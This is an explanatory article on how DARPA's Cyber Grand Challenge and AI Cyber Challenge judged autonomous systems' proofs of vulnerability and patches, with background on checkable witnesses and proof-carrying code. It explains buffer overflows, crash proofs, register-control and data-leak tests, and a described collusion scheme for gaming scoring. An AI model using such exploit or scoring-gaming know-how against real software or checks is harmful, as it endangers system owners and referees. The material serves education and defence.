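# Proofs of vulnerability and tested patches in DARPA's autonomous cyber competitions

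## The two competitions and what the machines had to hand in

The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC, 2023–2025) were public contests in which computer systems searched software for security flaws and repaired them without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, organised both, the second jointly with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Each team built a program, called a cyber reasoning system, to find and repair the flaws, and could not intervene once a scored event began.

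DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) called this work an artisan process in which skilled analysts, assisted by software tools, often spend weeks or months on one problem. DARPA wanted a machine to do the whole job and to show its results in a form that another machine could check, partly because, as *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explained, there would be too many submissions to score by hand. So a system handed in a repair and a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or scripted interaction that makes the flawed program visibly misbehave when a referee runs it.

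### A flaw, a crash and a one-line fix

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended, such as shut down or run the outsider's instructions.

One of the Cyber Grand Challenge's practice programs is small enough to explain a vulnerability in full. Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge*, a page in the contest's public archive, describes a palindrome detector, a service that receives text over a network and checks whether it reads the same backwards. A West Point cadet wrote it as his first program in C. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the incoming text, enough for 64 plain letters, but reads up to 128 bytes at a time.

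The palindrome detector has space for 64 letters. The word "level" fits, and the detector reports a palindrome. If the input is 128 letter As, the first 64 fill the space. C does not stop a program from writing past the end, so the other 64 overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. The space is on the stack, where a program keeps its short-term working data, including the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current part of the program finishes. The extra As overwrite that address. When that part finishes, the processor tries to continue from an address made up of As, where there is no code to run, and the operating system shuts the program down.

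That forced stop is a crash. Programmers call the reserved space a buffer, and this kind of mistake a buffer overflow. A crash harms anyone relying on the service, but an attacker who picked the overflowing bytes carefully could do more by writing in a working address to control what the computer does next.

The repair is to read no more than the space can hold. In simplified form:

```
- read(network, text, 128);
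+ read(network, text, 64);
```

With that change the 128 As no longer spill over, and "level" still gets the right answer. Deleting the line would also stop the crash, but the detector could then receive no text. A referee therefore has to test a repair with both the bad input and ordinary inputs, to see whether the program still works.

The cadet wrote source code, the text in which people write programs. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The number 128 is easy to read in the source, but in the binary it is one value among many instructions, and the programmer's comments are gone. The Cyber Grand Challenge gave its competitors only binaries, while AIxCC gave them source code. AIxCC systems submitted each patch, or repair to a program, as a diff, a list of lines to remove and lines to add like the pair above. Cyber Grand Challenge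 systems had to return a complete repaired program, known as a replacement binary.

Fuzzing is a common automatic way to look for bad inputs. A tool runs the program on a large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It would probably find the palindrome flaw quickly, since almost any sufficiently long line triggers it. Large programs are harder to fuzz because much of their code is far from any single entry point, so testers write harnesses, small programs that each feed supplied bytes into one part of the software. A harness for the palindrome detector would skip the network and pass the bytes straight to the code that checks them.

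Not every overflow causes a crash. A line of 65 letters might overwrite a single unimportant byte, and the program would keep running. A sanitizer catches such cases. It consists of checks that the compiler adds when it builds the program, and it stops the program with a report at the first forbidden step, here the writing of the 65th byte. Team Atlanta, one of the AIxCC finalists, describes sanitizers as detecting bugs long before a crash would occur. Each kind of sanitizer detects a different class of error. Java, the other language in AIxCC, already guards against ordinary buffer overflows, so its sanitizers detect other problems, such as a program running a command that an attacker has put in its input.

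### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Of the 104 teams that registered in 2014, 28 got through two rehearsals and took part in the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, according to DARPA (2015). Every system received the same 131 previously unseen binaries and had 24 hours to find the flaws, prove them and return repaired versions. The contest's developers knew of 590 flaws in the set. For comparison, DARPA said a typical contest for human experts involves about ten pieces of software over 48 hours.

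The systems had little information beyond the binaries themselves. Price and colleagues recount that some binaries came with a short recording of network traffic, from which a system could infer the program's purpose. The event approximated a single round of the final, but the systems did not yet attack one another.

DARPA had the software written for the contest. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, which collects 250 of these programs along with the competitors' submissions, describes network services for tasks such as transferring files. Each had its own unfamiliar protocol and at least one planted memory flaw that network input could trigger. Studying one service in advance did not help a team with the next, and the flaws put no real users at risk. The services ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. These conditions made the experiment clean, but the services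 differed from the large, old and untidy programs that defenders maintain.

Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON. Each defended its own copies of the same services and attacked the other six systems' copies. The match lasted 96 rounds. The organisers added and removed 82 services on a fixed schedule, keeping each active for at least 15 rounds.

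Each round consisted of 270 seconds of evaluation followed by at least 30 seconds of scoring. During evaluation, the referee ran up to 1,050 tests from each service's author and mixed the opponents' PoVs in with them, so a system watching its own traffic had to tell attacks from ordinary use. A system could replace a service's binary or install a filter on its network traffic, but either change took the service offline for the next round. Opponents received a copy of the change before it went live and could search it for remaining flaws.

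DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* programme page gives the final's length as nearly twelve hours, but the start and end times that Lunge Technology took from the event log are a little over nine hours apart. The final's ninety-six rounds of at least 300 seconds come to at least eight hours, which fits the log better.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC kept the rule that no human could step in but changed most of the rest of the contest. Its competitors worked on real open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. They could also use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can read and write code. These models were not available in 2016. In *SoK*, a study of the contest based on the organisers' database and the finalists' code, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call AIxCC a spiritual successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft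 and OpenAI supported the contest with model credits, cloud credits or expertise.

The semifinal ended at DEF CON in August 2024. Zhang and colleagues count 42 teams, and DARPA (2024) reported receiving nearly 40 systems; both can be right if a few teams never submitted a system. The systems worked on modified versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, Jenkins (which automates the building and testing of software) and Apache Tika (which extracts text from documents). The organisers had planted flaws in all five. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), the systems had no internet access and could use only approved commercial models, through a central gateway. Seven teams advanced.

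DARPA relaxed some of these limits for the final. Teams ran their systems on rented cloud computers and could bring models they had trained themselves, provided the organisers approved them beforehand and the teams released them publicly. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Three unscored practice rounds began in April 2025. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June, and it was under way by 2 July, when Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, published *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August, so many accounts date the whole final to that month.

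The scored round ran for about 143 hours. It contained 53 challenges, each a version of a project for the systems to search, but five had no harness and were worth no points. Zhang and colleagues trace the other 48 to 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest, libexif, which reads the data cameras store in photographs, has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines and came with 47 harnesses. The organisers planted 63 flaws across the 48 challenges. Eight challenges had no planted flaws and were included only so that the systems could look for real, unreported ones, which also earned points.

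In 16 of the scored challenges, a system had to search an entire project for flaws. In the other 32, it received a project and a proposed change, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. Open-source maintainers face much the same task when a contributor sends them new code.

DARPA defined a vulnerability in the final as something that enables a crash reachable through a harness, so teams scored nothing for a real weakness that no harness could reach. "Crash" covered more than the palindrome example suggests. According to lkmidas (2025), a member of one of the finalist teams, it included sanitizer reports and inputs that made a program run too long or use up its memory.

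### Proofs, repairs and referees

All four events called for both evidence of a flaw and a repair, in forms that varied with the software and the competition format.

| Event | Proof of a flaw | Repair | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier, 2015 | A scripted input that crashes the original binary | A replacement binary | An automatic referee, using the service author's functionality tests and PoVs from the author and rival systems |
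| Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | A program that attacks an opponent's running service and either controls its crash or extracts secret data | A replacement binary, a network filter or both | An automatic referee in every round, using the author's functionality tests and live attacks by opponents |
| AIxCC semifinal, 2024 | Input bytes for a harness, plus the code change that introduced the flaw and the sanitizer expected to report it | A diff aimed at one flaw the system had already proved | An automatic scoring server with sanitizers and both public and private tests; the organisers verified the results |
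| AIxCC final, 2025 | Input bytes that reliably crash the software through a named harness | A diff to C or Java source code, with or without a PoV from the same system | Automatic rebuilding, functionality tests and PoVs from all teams and the organisers, then a review after the round that could include people |

In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before repairing it. According to Zhang and colleagues, this rule held back entrants that wrote good patches but were weak at finding flaws. The final therefore let a system submit a patch for a flaw it had never triggered, and the referee tested that patch with the inputs other teams had found. The final also awarded points for verdicts on whether supplied vulnerability reports were true, and for "bundles" that correctly matched a system's proofs, patches and reports to one another.

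## How a result can be checked without trusting the system that produced it

In both contests the referee judged what a system submitted without considering how the system had produced it. Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring of the Cyber Grand Challenge, give four aims that led to this approach: fairness between methods, resistance to collusion, relevance to the real world, and scoring without expert judgement.

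Fair scoring could not require or forbid any particular way of finding or repairing a flaw. The referee could penalise only problems that showed in the finished product, such as a repaired program's excessive memory use. When a competitor asked whether a system had to isolate and remove a flaw or could submit any secure replacement, DARPA answered in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) that it set no requirements on the method. DARPA also declined to define a software flaw. In the contest, an input proved a flaw if it came in over the network and caused an effect that the referee's instruments could detect.

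Because DARPA scored without experts, it could not score anything that a machine could not determine, such as how many flaws a system had found. Thousands of different inputs can crash a program through the same buffer overflow, since the overflowing bytes can be almost anything. DARPA saw no way to tell such inputs from proofs of many separate flaws without subjective judgement, so in the qualifier it scored only one proof of vulnerability per program from each system.

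The qualifier was online and open to many entrants, so collusion was a concern. In one attack that DARPA considered, an entrant secretly registers several extra teams, which submit working PoVs that all contain a hidden marker. The entrant's own "repaired" program rejects any input containing the marker, so it appears to withstand many attacks although the flaw is still there. To limit such schemes, the organisers gave a repair no points unless it stopped at least one PoV written by the original program's author.

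The organisers tested function as well as security to keep the competition relevant to the real world. Price and colleagues point out that a perfectly secure program is very easy to write, because a program that does nothing has no flaws to attack. The organisers therefore had each program's author supply a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each with an input and a procedure for deciding whether the reply was right. The tests served as a specification of the program that a machine could check.

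A PoV can crash a program whether a person or a machine wrote it, so outputs could not show whether a system had worked alone. DARPA therefore needed a separate rule on human involvement. Team members could restart a failed server during the qualifier, but anyone who had studied the contest programs could no longer change the system, even to make a PoV more reliable.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

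Judging outputs is practical because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. If they try the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, they fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, however it was found. With well-chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take thousands of years of processor time, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

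Like the factors of a large number, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) is easier to check than to find. Systems in the qualifier had a day to search for flaws, but the referee only had to run each PoV and observe the result. In the final, a PoV had at most 15 seconds to demonstrate the flaw.

Computer scientists had worked on this idea for decades before the contests. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, began a theory of checkers for ordinary programs. Their checker tests a program's answer to one input, and it may run the program again on other inputs and make random choices. With high probability, it must reject a wrong answer and must accept if the program is right on every input. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject the answer.

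*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how to make checking easier by requiring more of the program. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. The checker receives the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts only if the witness proves the answer correct for that input. The checker must be simple, and a user must be able to see why a valid witness proves the answer. The user need not understand how the algorithm found the witness or why one exists.

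Mehlhorn and Näher maintained LEDA, a software library of algorithms, which included a test of whether a network of points and lines could be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The published method was correct, but LEDA's implementation had a bug that took them some days to find. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check. Later versions of the test return either a description of a suitable drawing or a part of the network that makes one impossible.

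A checker can still accept a wrong result if it tests too few properties. McConnell and colleagues warn that a checker for a program that sorts a list must confirm that the output contains the same items as the input, as well as that it is in order. Otherwise an empty list would pass, much as a program that does nothing would pass a test of security alone. The checker also needs its own copy of the input, in case the program has altered the original. For the same reason, a referee has to run a PoV on its own copy of the original software, not on one that the competitor supplies.

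If a check fails, the answer may still be right and only the witness bad, but the user rejects it either way. Bartsch and Goerigk, in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, applied this kind of filter to a safety-critical expert system, an older form of AI that solves problems in a specialist field. They checked each result as it appeared instead of verifying the whole program beforehand. Such a filter cannot make a system useful, since the system may produce nothing that passes, but it keeps the system's mistakes from reaching the user, provided that passing the check really implies a correct result. AIxCC systems could likewise submit hundreds of bad inputs without the referee recording a crash in a sound program.

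### One input against all inputs

A PoV and a patch support very different claims. If P is the original program and P′ is the repaired one, the claims are:

- Flaw: there is an input x on which P breaks.
- Repair: there is no input x on which P′ breaks, and P′ gives the same result as P wherever P behaved as intended.

One example is enough to prove the first claim. If the 128 letter As crash the palindrome detector, the detector has a flaw, however many other inputs it handles correctly. The second claim covers every possible input, so a single failure refutes it, but passing one test doesn't guarantee that the next input will pass.

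A referee also cannot try every possible input, and even a million tests would cover only a tiny fraction of them. If the repaired palindrome detector accepted only messages of exactly 64 bytes, there would still be 256^64 possible messages, a number with 155 digits. Most network services also accept long sequences of messages, and an earlier message may change how the service treats a later one.

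Price and colleagues write that the contest would have been unnecessary if some technique could list every exploitable flaw in a program. The organisers therefore treated security as relative, judging a repaired program by how well it resisted the attacks that authors and competitors had produced. They could be much firmer about the existence of a flaw, and called an input that triggers bad behaviour the most indisputable proof.

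The second half of the repair claim is even harder to check, because someone has to define "as intended". P's behavior on the inputs that expose the flaw doesn't show what was intended. On other inputs, P may have quirks that nobody wants as well as some that users depend on. A test suite records the intended answers only for the cases its author thought of, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong, as some did in AIxCC.

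### When a machine can check a claim about every case

Some claims about every case do have short witnesses. Suppose eight people have to work in pairs, and only some of them get on. A program returns three pairs, with two people left over, and reports that four pairs are impossible. A checker could go through all 105 ways to split eight people into four pairs. The program could instead return two groups, one of three people and one of five, where nobody gets on with anyone in the other group. The group of three can form at most one pair and the group of five at most two, so three pairs is the limit. The checker only has to confirm that no two people from different groups get on, and add the two limits.

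The number of possible pairings becomes very large for large groups, but a witness of this general kind always exists and stays easy to check. According to McConnell and colleagues, the LEDA program that solves the problem has 280 lines and its checker has 26. A checker that short may be simple enough to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes such proofs for checkers from the LEDA library, made with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

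A formal proof is the most general witness of this sort. Each statement in it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check the proof step by step, even if the conclusion covers infinitely many cases. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used such proofs to let an operating system accept software from untrusted sources. Their main examples were packet filters, small programs that pick out particular messages from network traffic. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything.

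In proof-carrying code, the kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, such as a list of which parts of memory a filter may read and write. A fixed procedure then derives a logical formula from the filter's machine instructions. If the formula is true, every memory access the filter can make, on any message, obeys the policy. The filter's author must prove the formula and attach the proof to the filter. The kernel computes the formula itself and checks the proof against it, which took between one and three milliseconds in the experiments. The kernel does this once, and the filter can then run at full speed with no further safety checks.

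The kernel does not have to trust the filter's author, only the proof checker and the policy. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will nearly always fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too.

This is the assurance that a tested patch lacks, but it has limits. Necula and Lee produced the proofs for their filters automatically, but the filters had no loops, and in general no automatic method can find every such proof. Their formula also described a simplified model of the processor that left out details such as timing. Most importantly, a proof establishes only what the policy specifies. If the policy covers only memory, a do-nothing program again passes, because a filter that stops immediately without reading any messages is safe. Excluding it requires a statement of what the filter should do.

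*Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the scheme of answer, witness and checker to tools that verify other software, so that users need not take a tool's verdict on trust.

The largest recent example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found them all on the line, but a single exception among the infinitely many others would have refuted the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof obtained with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step,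 according to the Lean and Mathlib communities in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

People can accept the result without reading 17 million lines or judging Claude's reliability. They still have to trust Lean's kernel, which checks the individual steps, and the computer that runs it, though independent checks make an undetected error there much less likely. They also have to accept the proof's axioms and confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would pass just as easily. They can check the theorem by reading its statement and the definitions it uses, which are tiny compared with the proof.

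Most large programs have no complete written statement of what they should do, so there is often no theorem to prove about a patch, and referees rely on tests instead. The Riemann hypothesis, by comparison, has a precise statement that mathematicians had agreed on for over a century.

### What a passed test still takes on trust

The trusted base of a check is everything that must work correctly for a pass to mean what it should. The competitor's system lies outside it, for PoVs and patches alike. What lies inside differs:

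| Part of the check | What a PoV needs from it | What a patch needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The build | The referee runs the same software that users run | The referee's rebuilt copy really contains the patch |
| The harness or network connection | It passes in the bytes as a real user or attacker could | It still reaches the repaired code |
| The sanitizer or crash detector | It reports no error that did not happen | It misses no error that did happen |
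| The set of attacks | One working input is enough | The inputs cover the different ways to trigger the flaw |
| The functionality tests | Nothing | They cover the behaviour that users rely on |
| The referee and its computers | They record the result correctly | They record the result correctly |

A crash can come from a fault in the harness rather than in the software being tested. Suppose a library function requires text of at most 64 letters, and every program that uses the library respects the limit. A harness that passes the function 128 letters will make it crash, but no attacker could cause the same crash in the finished product.

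If the detector misses a crash when checking a valid PoV, the PoV fails and its finder loses credit, but no one is misled about the software. The same fault can make a faulty patch appear to work. This happened in one of the rehearsals for the Cyber Grand Challenge, when the scoring system wrongly recorded that the author's PoV for one program had failed, which inflated the security scores of several replacement binaries. A competing team, FuzzBomb, noticed the error, and DARPA corrected the scores.

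Running the PoV on the unrepaired program as a control guards against part of this problem. If the PoV does not work there, its failure on the repaired version is no evidence of a repair. Cromulence's *ACES Phase I* (2021) describes test programs that the company built for a later DARPA programme, in which people and computers searched for flaws together. Each program came in an original and a repaired version. The PoV had to succeed on the original and fail on the repaired version, and both versions had to pass the functionality test.

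Chance can also make a check unreliable. A PoV that works on one run may fail on the next because the program uses random numbers or because the computer schedules its tasks differently. Price and colleagues wanted the same submissions to earn the same scores every time, so they supplied all the randomness in the game from a generator whose starting value, or seed, they knew. This let them replay a round exactly.

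That arrangement gave competitors reason to worry that the organisers might pick a seed that favoured one of them. DARPA therefore had each finalist submit a phrase, added one of its own, and used a published formula to scramble the phrases and combine them into the seed. A week before the finalists' deadline, DARPA posted a coded fingerprint of its phrase, which would expose any later change without revealing the phrase. This prevented DARPA and the finalists from tailoring their phrases to each other's.

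DARPA let competitors read and comment on the scoring formula, but did not let them see the code that took the measurements. It said no available technology could guarantee the integrity of such code once adversaries had studied it. Competitors could check DARPA's work only through its results, which is how FuzzBomb caught the error.

### Proving a flaw without revealing the input

In both contests the referee received the PoV itself. In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, the opponent under attack also received it and could try to reuse it. Researchers outside the contests face a similar problem, because the best evidence that a flaw exists is a working attack, which anyone who receives it could try to use.

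A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. To prove that a program has a vulnerability, the finder runs it on the secret input, records each step, and expresses the record as a long list of equations. The equations can all hold only if every step follows from the one before by the processor's rules and the run ends in a forbidden act, such as a write outside a buffer. The cryptography lets a checker confirm, with a negligible chance of error, that the finder has numbers that satisfy all the equations, without seeing the numbers. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) produced proofs of this kind for known flaws in older versions of real software. One was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read secrets from a server's memory.

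Checking this kind of proof relies on more components being correct than running the input does. These include the cryptography and the translation of the program into equations, and a mistake in either could cause a nonexistent flaw to be accepted. A valid proof shows the software's maintainers that their program has a flaw, but they still need the input or a description of the mistake to repair it.

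## Proving a flaw: crashes, controlled crashes and leaked secrets

The organisers changed what counted as a proof of vulnerability (PoV) at each of the four events, starting from an ordinary crash.

### The 2015 qualifier: a crash is enough

A system in the qualifier wrote its PoV in XML, a text format for structured data. The file described an interaction with the service, which the referee carried out on the original binary to see how the program ended. According to Price and colleagues, either a segmentation violation or an illegal instruction fault counted as success. A segmentation violation happens when a program tries to use memory it has no permission to use, as the palindrome detector does when the processor jumps to an address made of As. An illegal instruction fault happens when the processor reaches bytes that do not encode an instruction it can carry out.

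The processor and operating system detect both faults, so the referee needed no information about the program. A working PoV doubled a team's score for that program, as long as the team's replacement binary had earned some points.

This test misses much of the harm an attacker can do, because that harm involves no fault. In the qualifier, leaking stored passwords to a stranger would not have counted as proof of a flaw if the service kept running normally. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Qualifier Challenge* describes a more awkward case, a service that supports symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to other files. The service checks links poorly, so an attacker can place files anywhere, including in a protected directory whose contents the server runs from time to time. Placing a file there does not cause a crash, so to earn credit a system would have had to place a file that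 crashed the server when the server ran it.

The same service also doesn't detect links that form a loop. Following such a loop makes the program call itself repeatedly until it runs out of stack space and crashes. This flaw is less serious than the first because it lets an attacker stop the service but not run code on it. However, it fits the qualifier's test more directly.

### The 2016 final: controlling the crash

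In the final, a crash alone scored no points. A PoV had to pass one of two tests, which Price and colleagues describe as stand-ins for real attacks. Type 1 represented an attacker running code on someone else's machine, and Type 2 represented the theft of secret data.

Each PoV was now a program, which the referee ran against an opponent's copy of the service. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* ("CFE" is the Cyber Grand Challenge final event) explains that the PoV had a network connection to the service and a separate channel to the referee. It used the second channel to settle what would count as success on that attempt, a step DARPA called negotiation. A PoV had to be a program because a fixed script could not adapt its messages to the referee's answer. Teams used to the qualifier's format could still write in XML, which a DARPA tool translated into C source code for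 compiling.

A Type 1 PoV had to crash the service with particular values in two of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working with. One was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the instruction to run. The other was a general-purpose register, which the PoV picked from a list of eight. Each register held 32 bits, and an attempt went as follows:

1. The PoV announced a Type 1 attempt.
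2. It stated which bits of the instruction pointer it could control, which general-purpose register it had picked, and which bits of that register it could control. It had to claim at least 20 bits in each.
3. The referee replied with the value, 0 or 1, that each of the claimed bits had to take.
4. The PoV attacked the service.
5. When the service crashed, the referee compared the two registers with the values it had set. Every claimed bit had to match.

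A PoV failed if it claimed fewer than 20 bits in either register. Flaws that give only partial control could still qualify, and the sample claims in DARPA's documentation cover exactly 20 bits each.

Crashing the palindrome detector with 128 As would have passed in the qualifier. It would almost certainly have failed in the final, because that input always leads to the same address, and a PoV could pass reliably only if it could send the processor to any address the referee chose. An attacker with that control could choose an address that does damage, so a passing PoV gave the referee good evidence of a serious flaw without causing the damage.

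### The odds of a lucky crash

Suppose a PoV always crashes the service at the same address and the referee picks its values at random. Each claimed bit then has a one in two chance of matching, so the chance that 20 bits all match is

1 / 2^20 = 1 / 1,048,576,

or about one in a million. The general-purpose register has to match as well. If the referee picks its values independently, the chance that both match is 1 / 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

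These odds hold because the PoV had to claim its bits before seeing the referee's full 32-bit value for the instruction pointer. If it could see the value first, on average 16 of the 32 bits would match by accident, and at least 20 would match about 11% of the time. In those cases, the PoV could claim only the matching bits and pass that half of the test without controlling anything.

### Stealing four secret bytes

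For Type 2, the organisers put secret data in every service. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, a guide for service developers, specifies a 4,096-byte page at a fixed address in each program's memory. The organisers filled this page with new pseudorandom bytes for every connection, so a value stolen on one connection was useless on the next.

A PoV began by declaring a Type 2 attempt to the referee, which replied with the page's address and size and the number of bytes required, which was four in the final. The PoV then had to get the service to reveal four consecutive bytes from anywhere in the page, without needing to crash it, and pass them to the referee, which could check them against the page's contents.

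Four bytes can take 2^32 different values, or about 4.3 billion. A guess has many chances to be right, though, because the four bytes may start at any of 4,093 positions in the page (the last three bytes are too close to the end). The chance that a random guess appears somewhere in the page is therefore close to

4,093 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 / 1,049,000.

A blind guess in a Type 2 attempt had almost the same chance of succeeding as one matching 20 bits in one register, but Type 1 required two such matches. A blind guess was therefore about a million times more likely to succeed in Type 2 than in Type 1.

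One guess did succeed. Price and colleagues report that some teams, when they had no working PoV for a service, submitted generic ones, since failed attempts cost nothing. One team's generic PoVs simply guessed at the secret bytes, and on one occasion the guess was right. This is less surprising than the odds suggest, because a system could make ten attempts per round against each service of each opponent. If a system had guessed at every opportunity against all 82 services, for the minimum of 15 rounds each, it would have made

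82 × 15 × 6 × 10 = 73,800

guesses, with about a 7% chance of at least one success. The habit probably did the team little good, since at least twice its system replaced a working PoV with a guessing one, which then failed to score.

The negotiated values made lucky proofs very rare but not impossible. The organisers could have made luck negligible by asking for eight bytes of data instead of four, which would have cut the chance per guess to about one in 4.5 quadrillion. Even with four, a PoV that succeeded round after round was very unlikely to have done so by luck.

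Type 2 proofs could demonstrate flaws that the qualifier's test missed. Rogers, a programmer at Cromulence, wrote a service with user accounts and files. One file contained four of the secret bytes. A counting mistake in the program let a visitor's input overwrite the current user name. A system that noticed this could exploit it to read the secret file with the service's ordinary command for displaying files, which is a serious breach of privacy but does not crash the program.

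But any disclosure of the page counted as a flaw, even if the service's author had intended it. DARPA encouraged authors to make the page part of a service's normal work, for example as a table of login details or the plan of a maze. In its guide, DARPA did not forbid services to reveal parts of the page, but it warned authors that any four consecutive bytes would count as proof. An author who forgot this could have written a service that revealed a "proof" while working as designed.

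### The AIxCC semifinal: proof of understanding

A PoV in AIxCC was a set of input bytes that a harness fed to the software, with no negotiation or secret page. A system therefore had to show that an error existed, but not that an attacker could exploit it. AIxCC was meant mainly to help maintainers, and for them an error alone is often reason enough for a repair.

In the semifinal, the referee accepted a PoV only if one of its sanitizers reported an error. DARPA based these sanitizers on six existing tools. Two detect memory errors in the Linux kernel, three detect various errors in other C programs, and Jazzer covers Java.

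The semifinal also required a "proof of understanding" with each PoV. In a draft of the rules, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), this meant naming the harness and the sanitizer that would catch the flaw, and listing the lines of code that contributed to it. A system that named the wrong sanitizer would have lost its points for the PoV, but the lines of code would not have affected its score.

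Trail of Bits, which later became a finalist, warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* that the sanitizer rule could lead the referee to reject a valid PoV over a difference in labels. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for writing outside a buffer, reading outside a buffer and improper operations on a buffer in general, and all three could correctly describe the same flaw. The problem would arise if DARPA had a separate sanitizer for each entry but accepted only one of them. Trail of Bits recommended broader categories.

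The final version of DARPA's semifinal rules kept the sanitizer requirement, but a system now had to name the commit that introduced its flaw instead of the lines of code. A commit is one recorded change in a project's history, and each has a unique identifier. The organisers had given each project a new history, which began with one large commit and continued with smaller ones. Only flaws from the later commits counted, and no commit introduced more than one planted flaw. A machine could easily check the named commit, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which lines contribute to a flaw.

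A system could show this "understanding" without knowing much about the flaw. It could find the right commit mechanically, by running its PoV on one version of the project after another until the crash first appeared, and it could read the sanitizer's name in the crash report. The requirement did make a system connect a crash to a particular change, which would save a maintainer some work.

DARPA dropped the proof of understanding from the final. Its guide to the final doesn't explain why, but the proof would have had little use in the new format. A system that had to search a whole project could find real flaws that long predated the contest. In the other challenges, the referee supplied the change to examine, so naming it would have proved nothing. Systems instead earned points for connecting their findings in bundles.

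DARPA also stopped requiring that a sanitizer cause the crash, so a proof could now rely on a timeout or exhausted memory, which the fuzzing engine can detect by itself.

### What a system sent in the final

According to DARPA, a complete PoV submission in the final had six parts:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Challenge | Which version of which project the PoV applies to |
| Harness | The small program that will receive the input |
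| Sanitizer | The kind of error detection to build into the software, if any |
| Engine | The fuzzing tool that runs the harness; always libFuzzer |
| Architecture | The type of processor; always x86_64, the type in most desktop computers and servers |
| Input | The bytes themselves |

In the semifinal, a system used the sanitizer field to predict which sanitizer would report the error. In the final, the referee used the field to choose which version of the software to build and run, so a good input could fail if the system had picked the wrong version.

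The referee checked that the submission was complete and gave the system a tracking number. It then ran the named harness on the input, using the same standard tools the organisers had supplied to the teams, and looked for a crash. It rejected any PoV that did not reproduce the crash reliably and counted it against the system's accuracy, which could lower the team's score.

A valid PoV also had to demonstrate a problem in the project, not just in its harness. PoVs that showed only a harness problem earned no points, but DARPA did not count them against accuracy, perhaps because a machine cannot always tell the two kinds of problem apart. A harness that misuses a library may cause a crash deep inside the library's code.

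In challenges built around a proposed change, an input that also crashed the earlier version earned nothing, because it had found an older problem.

A valid PoV was worth

2 × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

points. This comes to 2 points at the start of a challenge, 1.5 halfway through and 1 at the deadline. The formula made no allowance for how dangerous the flaw was. If a system sent several PoVs for one flaw, only the last one scored, so a late duplicate could cost it part of a point.

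Outsiders can now examine how AIxCC judged the submissions in its final, because its *Open Source Archive* includes the server that received them and the software that calculated the scores.

### When the systems and the referee got different results

A competing system normally tested a PoV before submitting it because the referee penalised failures. The test was reliable only if it matched the referee's, and in several cases it did not.

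Some flaws depend on what an earlier run has left behind in memory. Zhang and colleagues describe one that was planted in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers. The flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have seen the crash. Systems that ran the input only once got no crash and discarded a valid proof of vulnerability.

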